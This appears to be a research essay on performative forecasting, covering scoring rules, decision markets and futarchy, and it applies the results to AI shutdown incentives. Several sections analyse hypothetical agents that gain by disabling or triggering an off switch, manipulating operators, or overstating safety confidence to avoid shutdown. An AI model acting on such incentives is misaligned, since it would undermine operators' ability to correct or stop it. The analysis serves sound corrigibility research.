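Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem can arise under every strictly proper rule. For any forecast other than complete certainty, they construct a world in which it is the only fixed point but another forecast scores higher. They start from a world where every forecast comes true. Since G is not flat, some other forecast scores higher there than the chosen one. They then change the world slightly, so that after any other forecast, the true probability is a little closer to the chosen forecast than the one made. The chosen forecast is now the only one that is exactly right, but the scores have barely changed, so the other forecast still scores higher.

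Their second theorem shows that such worlds are typical. If the relationship between forecasts and outcomes is drawn from a sufficiently smooth random distribution, then, excluding reports that give some outcome zero probability, the probability that a best report is also a fixed point is zero. With two outcomes, an honest report can be best only if the stake is zero at that point or the forecast has no influence there. The theorem concerns only exact honesty, and a principal may not mind an error of a tenth of a percentage point.

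Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also limit the size of the error. For two outcomes, their bound amounts to

error ≤ influence × stake ÷ curvature

Influence is how much the true probability moves for each point the forecast changes, and curvature is how quickly the stake changes with the report. Under the quadratic rule, the curvature is always 4. A report of 85% carries a stake of 1.4, so with an influence of 0.3 the error is at most 0.3 × 1.4 ÷ 4 = 0.105, or 10.5 points, which equals the error in the example. Before seeing the report, the principal knows only that the stake is at most 2, so the error could be as large as 15 points.

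When influence is below 1, dividing the bound by (1 − influence) gives the maximum distance between the report and the fixed point. In the example, this is 0.105 ÷ 0.7 = 0.15, which is again the exact distance. In the simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, at every level of influence up to 0.5, at least one forecasting problem reached both bounds. The logarithmic rule did not eliminate errors either. The 2022 post reports errors of up to about five points under it when influence was 0.25.

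As influence approaches 1, the second bound becomes useless, and a report can be nearly accurate even though the forecaster has completely changed the event. In one of their examples, the only fixed point is 80%, and each percentage point the forecast drops below that lowers the true probability by 0.97 points. The honest forecast of 80% earns 0.68 under the quadratic rule. A forecast of 0% earns 0.952, because it lowers the true probability to 2.4% (scores calculated here from their formula). A principal who checked only accuracy would find an error of 2.4 points and might be satisfied.

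### Near honesty at a very uneven price

The principal can shrink the error bound by choosing a rule whose curvature is large compared with the stake. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules, such as one based on G(q) = e^(Kq). The ratio of stake to curvature is then 1/K at every report, so the principal can make the best report as accurate as they like by choosing a large enough K. With K = 30, the forecaster in the worked example would report 71.4%, and the true probability would be 70.4%.

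Under this rule, however, accuracy matters far more at some probabilities than at others. With K = 30, a small misreport reduces the forecaster's expected reward about 160,000 times as much when the true probability is 70% as when it is 30%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody could sensibly pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the rewards are large. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee is similarly uneven, even for probabilities between 25% and 75%. The unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

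These rules reduce dishonesty but still give the forecaster a stake in the event. Since e^(Kq) rises with q, the forecaster always gains if the event becomes more likely. In the bank example, where forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each prove accurate, a forecaster under a sufficiently steep exponential rule would report a chance close to 90%. The newspaper would receive an almost accurate forecast, but the bank would probably fail.

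With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee even nearly honest forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any given level of influence, the worst-case error has a positive minimum that holds for every proper scoring rule. When influence is small, this minimum is at least roughly proportional to it. The exponential construction above doesn't carry over because its curve bends only along the probability of a single outcome, whereas forecasts over three outcomes can vary in two directions.

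To see how large errors might be in ordinary cases, they simulated forecasts over five outcomes under the quadratic rule. They generated 1,000 random ways for forecasts to influence outcomes and dropped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the best report was on average 0.100 away from the true distribution, the same distance as overstating one outcome's probability by about seven percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. The distance was below 0.076 in half of the runs and above 0.138 in a quarter.

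Influence explained only part of the variation in error, with a correlation of 0.31. The location of the fixed point had a stronger effect, so a principal can't easily judge a forecast's reliability from influence alone. These were random linear worlds, however, and the figures give little evidence of how strongly real audiences react to forecasts.

### Paying for more than the report and the outcome

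The convexity theorem applies to payments that depend only on the report and the outcome. A principal who can observe something else has more options.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the scoring rule. An expert may incur a penalty if the report differs from the probability that would have held without its influence, and the expected penalty grows with the difference. In one of Chan's two models, the true probability moves towards the forecast, as it might when a prediction of inflation makes people buy early. In the other, an extreme forecast moves the probability back towards 50%, as it might when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home.

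Chan proves that under either model, and with any strictly proper rule, no finite audit penalty makes honesty the best policy, except when the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. The expected penalty for a very small lie is too small to offset the gain from influence, but audits do shrink the lie. In the worked example, Chan's formula for the first model gives a best report of 85% without audits. If the expected audit penalty is the squared gap between the report and the original probability, and the score also deducts the squared error, the best report falls to 74.3%. An audit penalty ten times larger lowers it to 70.6%.

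Chan also compared the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules numerically. Experts overstated probabilities above 50% in the first model and understated them in the second. No rule produced the most honest reports in every case, so a principal who doesn't know how people will react can't rely on picking the right one.

Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed salary and relying entirely on the audits. The expert then has no stake in the event and minimises the expected penalty by being honest. The flat fee is useful here because the audits check the report separately. But the principal must be able to tell when a forecast is wrong, and a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. Chan also doubts that anyone knows how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

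Boeken and colleagues start with conditional forecasts, which state the probability of an outcome under each possible response. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%, and many cases occur exactly when they don't order it. No single probability of many cases is correct, but the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials do, because the forecast affects the cases only through their decision.

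Conditioning gives the forecaster a correct answer but no reason to report it. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who falsely predicts terrible traffic on a road where jams are hard to foresee. Drivers switch to a more predictable road, so the forecaster scores well there and nobody tests the false prediction.

A theorem shows that no scoring rule can rule out every case where a false forecast scores better than the truth by changing what people do, if a wrong forecast about a predictable outcome can score higher than a correct forecast about an unpredictable one. Suppose an event has a 95% chance of happening after one action and a 50% chance after another, and people take the first action only if the forecast is exactly 90%. Under the quadratic rule, the false forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.90, while the true forecast of 50% leads to the other action and has an expected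 score of 0.50. Nobody would react to forecasts in exactly this way, but the theorem implies that a principal needs to know something about how people will react, or to observe more than a single outcome.

Their first remedy relies on knowing how the user reacts to the forecast. If the user always takes the action that looks best under the forecast, the principal can reward the forecaster according to the user's utility, so the forecaster still has a stake in the outcome, but the same one as the user. Adding a small score for accuracy then makes the forecast for the chosen action correct. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and any two actions differ by more than 0.1 in expected utility, an accuracy score of at most 0.1 can never make it worthwhile to mislead the user into a worse action. The principal must know a lower limit for that difference, and the forecast must affect the outcome only through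 the user's choice.

The second remedy removes the reward for predictability by penalizing the forecaster only for the gap between the forecast and the true distribution. The principal doesn't know the true distribution, but Boeken and colleagues show that an unbiased estimate of the gap is enough, and that two outcomes under the same forecast and the same response can provide that estimate.

Their formula with two outcomes gives these payments for a forecast p of a yes-or-no event (worked out for this comparison). The forecaster pays (1 − p)² if the event happens both times and p² if it never happens, and receives p(1 − p) if it happens once. If the true probability is q, the forecaster pays (p − q)² on average. In the worked example, the forecaster would lose 0.011 on average by reporting 85% and nothing by reporting 70%, so it would report 70%.

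Unlike a scoring rule, this method has the same expected payment for every accurate forecast. A forecaster that could make either a 10% or a 90% forecast accurate would have no reason to favour one over the other, but it would still gain by influencing events to match an inaccurate forecast. The method also needs independent repetitions under the same forecast, which are available for a city's morning traffic but not for the failure of a particular bank.

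So far, the forecaster's stake has come from the payment rule. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill, 2026) considers an expert who also has a private stake in the decision, such as a manager whose division would grow if the firm expanded. If the principal knows the size of this stake, it can compensate the manager for it. But suppose two different stakes are possible at every belief, and the principal asks only for the belief. Cowgill proves that any scheme that makes honesty optimal must then ignore the report when choosing the action, however close the two stakes are.

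The theorem holds because the payments determine how an honest manager's expected payoff changes with the manager's belief. The payments are the same for managers with either stake, so the difference between the two managers' expected payoffs is the same at every belief. That difference equals the gap between their stakes multiplied by the probability that the firm expands, so this probability can't depend on the report. Cowgill shows that the principal can use the forecast by asking about both the belief and the stake, although it may have to pay the manager extra.

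### The same argument for an off switch

An agent that may face shutdown may have to choose a plan suited to a particular probability, even though it doesn't have to report one. Boeken and colleagues note that when someone acts on a forecast, that person's utility works as a proper score for it. This lets us apply the straight-line argument to an agent's plans. The derivation that follows is new.

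Suppose an agent must choose among three plans before it knows whether its operator will press the shutdown button. It can prepare to hand over its work, start a long job that is worthless if interrupted, or hedge by working in short stages.

| Plan | Utility if the operator presses | Utility if not | Expected utility at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Ignore | 0 | 10 | 5 |
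| Hedge | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the agent knows whether the operator will press the button, it can get 10 either way, which makes the rewards seem balanced. It doesn't get 10 if it is uncertain. Let q be the probability of a press and W(q) the value of the best plan given q. Each plan's expected utility is a straight line in q, and W is the highest of the three lines at each q, just as G is the highest of the lines for different reports. W is 10 when a press is certain, 10 when it is impossible and 7 at even odds.

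At even odds, the agent would therefore give up as much as 3 units to settle the matter in either direction. It might disable the button or trick the operator into pressing it, and a corrigible agent must do neither. It could also gain the 3 units by asking the operator to decide early, which would usually be harmless, but its utility function does not distinguish between these methods.

An agent that can influence the event only slightly may have no incentive to do so. Between 30% and 70%, hedging is the best plan and W is flat, so an agent at 50% gains nothing by moving the probability to 60%. If it could move the probability to 80%, it would switch to preparing and gain 1 unit.

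A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't remove the agent's stake in the event. If the designer adds 5 units for a press, a certain press is worth 15, certainty of no press is worth 10 and even odds are worth 9.5. The two certain cases average 12.5, which is still 3 units more than even odds, and this gap is the same for any fixed reward. The agent therefore still gains from making the outcome certain, and the reward only changes which outcome it prefers.

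The compensating term removes the agent's incentive to influence the operator, because each plan then earns the same with or without a press. Preparing for shutdown always earns 0, hedging 7 and ignoring shutdown 10. The agent therefore always ignores shutdown, even when it knows a press is coming. If the probability of a press is 90%, ignoring shutdown is worth only 1 unit by the designer's original figures, whereas preparing is worth 9.

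This trade-off holds whatever the particular numbers are. Suppose W is equally high at every probability, and take the plan that is best at even odds. Its line touches W there and can't rise above it anywhere else, so it must be horizontal and equal W everywhere. That plan is therefore at least as good as any other at every probability, and an agent that is fully indifferent to the probability of a press never needs to adapt its plan to that probability. It follows that if no single plan is best at every probability, the agent has a stake in the press at some probabilities.

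This argument assumes that the agent maximises the expected value of a single utility function and chooses its plan before it learns whether there will be a press. It also assumes that the agent's utility depends only on the plan and the press, and that the agent can influence the press while giving up less utility than it gains. The idea behind performative stability is to plan as though one had no influence. An agent that did this could prepare for a likely press without seeing any benefit in causing one.

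The conflict also disappears if the same plan is best whether or not the event happens. A program that saves its work automatically and can stop at any moment has nothing to prepare, so being indifferent to shutdown doesn't make it perform worse. A machine carrying a heavy load may need advance warning so it can prepare.

Building on the second remedy of Boeken and colleagues, the designer could keep the agent preparing for a press by subtracting W(q) from its payoff, with q set to the actual probability of a press. The best plan would then be worth zero at every probability, so the agent would gain nothing by influencing the operator. At a 90% chance of a press, preparing for one would still be worth 8 units more than ignoring it.

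But the designer would have to know q, which the agent may have influenced, and an operator usually makes each decision only once. Even if the operator repeated the decision, the designer could not get an unbiased estimate of W(q) in this example, because the average of any payment based on a fixed number of independent decisions is a polynomial in q. Polynomials are smooth, and W has corners at 30% and 70%. The designer could approximate those corners with many observations, but the agent might still have a small stake in the press.

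## What goes wrong when a forecast decides what is done?

A forecast can also change the future because somebody has promised to act on it. Suppose a company asks a forecaster for each project's chance of success and funds the project with the highest chance. The forecaster then influences which project goes ahead, even if nobody outside the company reads the forecast.

The economist Robin Hanson designed markets for this purpose, a proposal he dates to April 1996 in *My Best Idea* (2026). In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 30 cents suggests a 30% chance. A decision market is a set of such markets, one for each available action, with refunds for all bets in the markets for actions that nobody takes. *Policy Markets*, an early page on the idea, gives the example of bets on whether the United States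 will go to war that are void if Clinton loses the election. Comparing their price with that of bets that are void if Clinton wins suggests how the election would affect the chance of war.

Something close to this existed in 1996, when the Iowa Electronic Markets let people bet on each party's vote share under each possible Republican nominee. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, use these markets to show how prices could help a party choose its nominee. Hanson would go further and let markets choose government policies. In his system, called futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and speculators bet on which policies would raise it.

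The refund exists because nobody learns what an untaken action would have led to, so only the forecast for the chosen action is tested.

### One expert and several actions

Othman and Sandholm analysed the incentives in 2010, starting with a single expert who has no personal interest in what the principal does. The expert reports each action's chance of success, the principal chooses an action by a fixed decision rule, and a scoring rule pays the expert according to whether that action succeeds.

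They prove in Theorem 1 that no scoring rule is strictly proper in this setting if the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that a given report always leads to the same action. Suppose two experts agree about action A but disagree about action B, and an honest report from either would lead the principal to choose A. Only A's result affects the payment, so the two experts agree on the expected pay for each report. Strict properness would require each expert to expect more pay from their own report than from the other's, which is impossible. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues extend the result to markets and to every decision rule that gives some action no chance of selection.

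Even if the principal can tolerate a wrong forecast for B, and needs only that A really is the right choice and that the forecast for A is honest, this weaker goal still restricts the payments. By Theorem 2, the expert must expect the same pay from either action at the boundary between them, where the smallest change in the report switches the decision. If A paid more at the boundary, an expert whose honest report fell just on B's side could switch the decision to A with a tiny lie and expect more pay.

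Suppose the principal always takes the action with the highest reported chance of success. Any report that gives two actions equal chances lies on a boundary, so an honest forecast of, say, 30% must earn the expert the same expected pay for either action. Expected pay therefore depends only on the chosen action's chance of success, and it must rise with that chance, or the expert will sometimes prefer the worse action. Symmetric rules, which treat success and failure alike, can't meet this requirement, because under them the expert expects as much pay for an honest 25% as for an honest 75%, and less for an honest 50% than for either. This result is Theorem 6, and it excludes the quadratic and logarithmic rules.

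Othman and Sandholm's example uses a logarithmic score. The numbers fit paying the expert 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual result. The true chance of success is 50% for action A and 25% for action B.

| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A | 50% | 10% |
| Forecast for B | 25% | 25% |
| Principal's choice | A | B |
| True chance of success | 50% | 25% |
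| Expert's expected pay | 0.70 | 0.756 |

The expert talks the principal out of the better action, A, because the worse one, B, is easier to predict. The forecast for B is exactly right and the false forecast for A is never tested, so a principal who kept records of the expert's accuracy would find nothing wrong. An asymmetric rule can avoid this problem for a single expert by paying more for an honest forecast when success is more likely.

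### Equal pay at the boundary and indifference to an off switch

Theorem 2 resembles utility indifference because both make two payoffs equal. This new derivation tests the resemblance using an agent that reports the probability that its next job will go safely. The operator shuts the agent down if the report is below 90%. If the job goes ahead, the agent's payment depends on the result under the quadratic rule. After a shutdown, nobody learns whether the job would have been safe, so the agent receives a fixed payment.

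An honest forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.82, so by Theorem 2 the fixed payment must also be 0.82. The agent then never gains by lying. If it believes the job has a 70% chance of going safely, an honest report leads to shutdown and earns 0.82, while a report of 90% would keep it running with an expected score of only 0.50. If it believes the chance is 95%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.905, which is more than the 0.82 it would get by reporting a figure low enough to cause its own shutdown.

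However, this agent is indifferent to shutdown only when it believes the chance is exactly 90%. At 95%, it would lose 0.085 if the operator shut it down for an unrelated reason, so it has an incentive to prevent that shutdown. Theorem 2 requires equal payoffs only at the point where the operator's decision changes, while utility indifference requires them whatever the agent does beforehand.

The designer could try to extend the equality by paying the agent, after any unrelated press, the score it would have expected according to its own report. An agent that reported 95% would then expect 0.905 with or without such a press. But it could raise this payment by claiming to be more confident than it is. If there is a one-in-ten chance of an unrelated press, an agent that believes 95% does best by reporting 100%, so the payment that makes it indifferent to the button also gives it a reason to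 lie about safety.

### Why a market does not correct the problem

Competition between traders may not expose a false forecast. In a market of the type that Othman and Sandholm studied, traders take turns changing the prices. Each receives the score for their new price minus the score for the price they replaced, so they profit by making the market more accurate, but only about the action that the principal takes.

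Their Theorem 8 shows that when the principal takes the action with the highest final price, traders can sometimes profit under any scoring rule by exaggerating a worse action's chance of success. In their example, the true chances are 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B, and the market opens at 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. A's price is already correct, so a trader who knows the true chances can gain only from B. If the trader honestly raises B's price to 0.75, the principal takes A, the market refunds the trades on B and the trader earns nothing. If the trader instead raises B's price to just above 0.80, the principal takes B. That price is much closer to B's true chance than 0.20 was, so the trader expects to earn about 0.15 under a quadratic rule that deducts half the squared error.

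The asymmetric rules that keep a single expert honest don't help here. They pay the expert more when the principal takes a better action, but a trader in this market is paid only for improving on the previous price. A is the better action, but its price is already right, so a trader can't make money on it.

The principal loses five percentage points in the example, but could lose far more. Under the same quadratic rule, an expert profits from pushing the worse action ahead whenever the exaggerated price is closer to that action's true chance than the old price was. An action with a true chance of 0.50 that opens at 0.20 could overtake a correctly priced rival with any chance below 0.80 (a new calculation).

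Later traders have no incentive to correct B's price. If another trader who knows the true chances lowers it from just above 0.80 to 0.75, the principal takes A, so the market refunds the trade and this trader earns nothing either.

A trader can also mislead the principal by understating the better action's chance of success. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Market prices imply a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a two-fifths chance for wind. The last expert to trade believes that solar's chance is only one-third and that wind's is correct. If the expert honestly corrects solar's forecast, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing. If the expert makes that correction but also claims that wind cannot make a profit, the company chooses solar and the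 expert expects to earn 2/9.

This lie is easier to correct, because one more informed trader could earn 0.32 (also a new calculation) under the same rule by restoring wind's price, since the company would then choose wind. Running the market for longer can therefore defeat a trader who talks down a good action, but even then nobody has a reason to correct the exaggeration in Othman and Sandholm's example. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) still cites Othman and Sandholm's result as evidence that prediction markets are hard to use for real decisions.

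### The compensated agent as a trader with a refund

The compensating term that Soares and colleagues proposed can be written exactly as a refundable bet (a new derivation). The bet is a contract that pays the value of the agent's ordinary work if nobody presses the shutdown button. If somebody does, the contract refunds its price, which is the average value of that work over the cases with no press. The contract's expected payoff therefore equals that average however likely a press is, and the compensated agent maximises this same quantity.

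A trader can profit from such a contract by arranging for the refund to apply in the bad cases. The agent in the coin example does this with the arm that presses the button on tails, and its incentive is stronger than a trader's. Suppose a trader pays 5 for a contract worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails, then secretly builds the arm. The trader now receives 10 on heads and a refund of 5 on tails, for an expected payoff of 7.5 and a gain of 2.5. The agent gains 5, because its formula recalculates the refund as 10 once the arm is in place. The trader would also struggle to find a seller at 5 if other people knew about the arm, but the agent doesn't need a seller.

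Holtman's version of the term works better because it uses the actual state of the world when the button is pressed. It resembles a contract that pays its current value at that moment instead of refunding the purchase price. After tails the contract is worth nothing, so the trader gains nothing by building the arm. This fix is hard to apply to a decision market, because paying out bets on an untaken action at their current value would require knowing what that action would have achieved, and the only available estimate is the price the traders have set.

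Theorem 1 also carries over. The expert's pay does not depend on beliefs about an action that the principal never takes, and the compensated agent in the construction example similarly gains nothing from machines that obey the button. A wrong forecast about a rejected project may do no harm to a principal choosing between projects, but an operator cares a great deal about what the machines do after someone presses the button.

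### Paying an expert who cares about the decision

The experts discussed so far care only about their scores. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012), Boutilier considers experts who also want a particular decision. For example, a company's strategy chief asks a division head to forecast demand for a new product and will fund its development if the forecast is high enough. The division head would gain influence from the project, and so has a reason to exaggerate demand.

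Suppose the division head values the project at 3 units and believes there is a 50% chance of high demand, and the strategy chief will fund the project if the forecast is 60% or above. Under the quadratic rule alone, an honest report earns an expected score of 0.50, while a report of 60% earns 0.48 plus the 3 units from the project. Boutilier's remedy is to deduct 3 units from the payment whenever the company funds the project. The false report is then worth 0.48 in total, less than the honest one.

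Boutilier proves that a payment scheme makes honesty optimal in this model only if the payment is a proper score for the forecast minus the expert's benefit from the actual decision and outcome.

Boutilier first derives a scheme that is the closest forecasting counterpart to the compensating term. It pays the expert according to how much more they value their favourite decision than the one the principal takes, much as the compensating term makes up for the ordinary work that an agent loses when it is shut down. But this is more than honesty requires. The principal only needs to deduct the value to the expert of the decision taken, and can replace the rest of the payment with any proper score.

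The top-up matters if the expert can refuse to take part, which an AI agent usually can't. An expert who stays silent might still get their favourite decision. Boutilier shows that honest reporting must therefore be worth at least as much to them as that decision if they are to take part whatever they expect the principal to do by default.

In Boutilier's scheme, the deduction is the expert's actual benefit instead of an average over selected cases, so the expert cannot inflate it by leaving cases out. Chen and colleagues point out in their 2014 paper that the scheme is limited to cases where the decision does not affect the quantity the expert predicts, so the principal can compare the forecast with the result whatever they decide. The company can check a demand forecast in this way only if demand becomes known even when it doesn't develop the product.

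When an operator shuts an agent down, often nobody finds out whether the cancelled job would have been safe. The agent with the 90% threshold therefore needs both corrections. If it also values running at 10 units, the operator must give it 10.82 units on shutdown, 10 to offset that value and 0.82 to satisfy Theorem 2 (a new calculation). Even with that amount, the agent would still have a stake in whether the switch was pressed for an unrelated reason whenever it was more than 90% confident.

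Boutilier's principal must also know how much the expert cares about each decision. If the principal knows each of these values to within some margin, the expert can gain at most twice that margin by lying. Consistently using one point in each range, such as the midpoint, halves that limit. With a margin of 0.02 units and midpoint estimates, an expert scored by the quadratic rule would never misreport a two-outcome forecast by more than 10 percentage points. Making the scores 100 times larger would reduce that maximum to one point. Small lies change the decision only near a threshold, where the principal has little to lose from choosing either action.

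This makes Cowgill's theorem about experts whose stake is uncertain less of a problem in practice, because a principal who accepts slight dishonesty can still use the forecast. An approximate correction protects a shutdown designer less. A larger lie lowers the expert's accuracy score by more, but nothing comparable limits an agent's interference with its off switch unless interfering itself lowers the agent's utility. If the compensating term is wrong by 0.02 units, the agent has a reason either to prevent a press that was certain to happen or to cause one that was certain not to, depending on the direction of the error, by any method that lowers its utility by less than 0.02 units.

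### The dispute over conditional and causal forecasts

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that decision markets fail even without manipulation. Someone choosing an action wants to know what it would cause. A market with refunds instead estimates what is likely to happen in cases where someone takes that action, which can differ from what the action would cause because the decision to take it may reveal something about the world.

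One of dynomight's examples is whether Tesla's board should fire Elon Musk. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but have also heard rumours that the board's chair wants to destroy Musk. A firing would suggest that the rumours are true and that the chair might damage the company. Traders could then expect a lower share price if Musk is fired than if he stays, even though the firing itself would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had already made this objection in general terms in 2015.

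Letting the market make the decision does not automatically solve this. Suppose a market will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price, and each contract pays $1 if its coin lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders should prefer A, but they may pay more for B if they expect someone to discover which kind of coin it is before the market closes. If B turns out to always land heads, they win. If it turns out to always land tails, its price collapses, the market flips A instead, and they get their money back.

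Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the nature of coin B a day before it closed. According to dynomight's account, traders knew that A had the better chance but bid B far above it. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that this bias arises only when traders set prices before new information arrives and somebody makes the decision after it arrives. In Bailey's market, the prices were right by the time it closed.

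To show that the bias can last until the close, dynomight proposed a version in which the market is as likely to close as to reveal the coin on any given day. Before either happens, a contract on B is worth about 74 cents (calculated here from those rules). If the market closes without a reveal, it flips B, which has a 59% chance of heads, even if coin A would land heads 70% of the time.

Hanson agrees that the prices in this version are badly biased, and proposes giving each possible decision time its own market, with the options to flip A, flip B or wait. Bets on flipping B today become void if the decision is to wait, so they no longer gain from a later discovery, and B's price falls to 59 cents. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson says more generally that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices do not contain, so either the market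 should decide directly or the people who decide should trade in it.

A commenter on dynomight's post raised a related objection, that the argument for overpaying assumes other traders will have checked the coin before the market selects it. If a trader's own bid would push B into first place, B may win without anyone having checked it, so that trader should bid only what they think B is worth.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes Hanson's condition with the example of a wasteful giant bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that a market approves such monuments only when the economy is strong, approval becomes a sign of prosperity. Contracts conditional on approval then trade at a higher price than those conditional on rejection, and the market approves the bull even though building it makes the country slightly poorer. The traders' shared belief creates this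 correlation without any information from outside the market.

The example depends on how much individual traders know. Suppose national welfare in good times will be 100 without the bull and 99 with it, and that rejection contracts trade at 60 because people associate rejection with bad times. A trader who is sure that times are good could buy rejection contracts until their price passed 99. The market would then reject the bull, and contracts bought for as little as 60 would pay 100 (a new calculation with illustrative figures). The belief that rejection goes with bad times can survive only if no trader has both the knowledge and the money to do this. According to the article, the bias is worst when information is scattered and each trader's estimate is poor, which is also when a decision maker has most to gain from a market.

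Even if Hanson's remedy removes this bias, the manipulation Othman and Sandholm describe remains. In their example, the trader already knows each action's true chance of success, and no new information arrives between the final price and the decision. The trader exaggerates B's chance because the honest correction would earn nothing.

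## Does randomising or intervening on the event remove the incentive to steer it?

In a decision market, a forecaster earns nothing for honestly correcting the forecast for an action that the principal won't take. Chen and colleagues therefore have the principal choose at random, giving every action at least a small chance. The principal then observes the outcome, scores the forecast for the chosen action, and divides that score by the probability of choosing that action.

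### Why the probability cancels out

In their energy example, the expert earns 2/9 (about 0.22) for correcting the market's forecast for solar, but only if the company then chooses solar. So when the company always takes the leading option, the expert also lies about wind. Suppose instead that the company takes the leading option 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time. The table shows the expert's expected pay, newly calculated under the same quadratic rule.

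| | Corrects solar honestly | Corrects solar and lies about wind |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company picks solar | 1% | 99% |
| Expected pay for the solar forecast | 0.01 × 100 × 0.22 = 0.22 | 0.99 × (1/0.99) × 0.22 = 0.22 |
| Expected pay for the wind forecast | 0 | 0.01 × 100 × (−0.32) = −0.32 |
| Total | 0.22 | −0.10 |

The lie still changes the company's choice, but that no longer helps the expert. An action with probability π contributes π × (1/π) × its expected score, so π cancels. The expert's expected total is the same as if the company had tested every action and run a separate prediction market for each, where honest forecasts maximise the expert's expected score.

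Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect questions that are unlikely to be graded, unless every question has some chance of being graded and counts for more the less likely it was to be chosen.

The principal must give every action some chance of being chosen, because experts have no reason to forecast honestly about an action that the principal never tests. Othman and Sandholm had left open how to pay experts when the choice is random. Chen and Kash (2011) answered this in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* by describing every proper payment scheme for every decision rule. A principal who consults a single expert can sometimes rule an action out, but only after exceptional reports. Each such report has another arbitrarily close to it after which the principal must give every action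 a chance.

### What randomising costs

An action that the principal takes 1% of the time needs payments 100 times as large. In the energy example, the honest expert gets nothing 99% of the time and otherwise wins or loses about 67 units, for an average gain of 0.22. The proofs assume that experts care only about their average pay, but few people would be indifferent to the risk in a gamble like this.

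Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, design a version in which traders buy contracts. A contract that would normally pay $1 pays $100 if it concerns an action with a 1% chance of being chosen. Traders who only buy can't lose more than they have spent, but the organiser can't know in advance how much it might owe.

The principal can keep payments small by taking unpromising actions more often. In one of Chen and Kash's schemes, the principal takes each action with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success. With two actions, the payment always stays between −2 and 2. But if the reported chances are 80% and 75%, the principal takes the better action only 52% of the time (calculated for this report).

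Even a 1% chance may be too much if the action could be disastrous. Experts may also doubt that the principal will go through with it, since by then the market has shown which action is worse. They need to trust that every action has a real chance of being chosen and that the principal will scale the payments to match, but they don't need to know the exact probabilities.

Experts must also be unable to tamper with the draw. The honest expert above expects about 22 units if the draw selects solar and nothing if it selects wind. If the expert could secretly raise solar's chance from 1% to 2% while the company still multiplied the score by 100, their expected pay would double (also a new calculation). The expert therefore has a large stake in the draw, even though they have none in what the market recommends.

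### Scoring a forecast against something else

In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) avoid randomising by changing what the experts predict. The principal privately holds some evidence about the actions, such as a test result, and asks the experts to forecast it. Because this evidence exists whatever the principal decides, the principal can score every forecast and always take the best action.

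In their simulations, the principal's signal about an action is right two-thirds of the time. An expert who gives a project an 80% chance of success should then report a 60% chance that the signal is favourable, and the principal can calculate the 80% from that report. However, the expert has less incentive to be accurate, because a 10-point error about the project becomes a 3.3-point error about the signal, which lowers the expert's expected score by only a ninth as much under the quadratic rule (new calculations). The simulated agents still learned to do about as well as a statistical model that had all their information.

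The experts' evidence must be independent of the principal's, apart from what both reveal about the project. A principal with no evidence can get some by giving one adviser a share of the profit, or by paying two people when their separate reports agree. Neither method works if the people giving this evidence collude with the experts.

The same idea would help in a new application, where an agent faces shutdown if it reports less than a 90% chance that its next job will go safely. The operator could have an inspector assess the job first, keep the verdict secret, and score the agent on how well it predicts that verdict. The score would be the same whether or not the job went ahead, so it would give the agent no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. The agent must not be able to influence the inspector, and the method does not remove any value the agent places on running.

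### Forecasts that nobody reads

These remedies work when a forecast affects the world through the principal's own decision. A newspaper that forecasts a bank run can't randomise what depositors do, but it can randomise whether they see the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle also relies on randomising whether the forecast is seen.

After the oracle answers a question, the system usually shuts it down with a reward of zero and then shows people the answer. Occasionally, a random "erasure event" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then stores the answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when its answer can't influence anyone, so its best answer is an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it.

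Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Investors and customers reacted to each published prediction, so the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 units made 7.8 after the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that were erased instead of published, but not for published ones. A published prediction for this company would have been correct only if it was 10.5, a figure calculated for this report.

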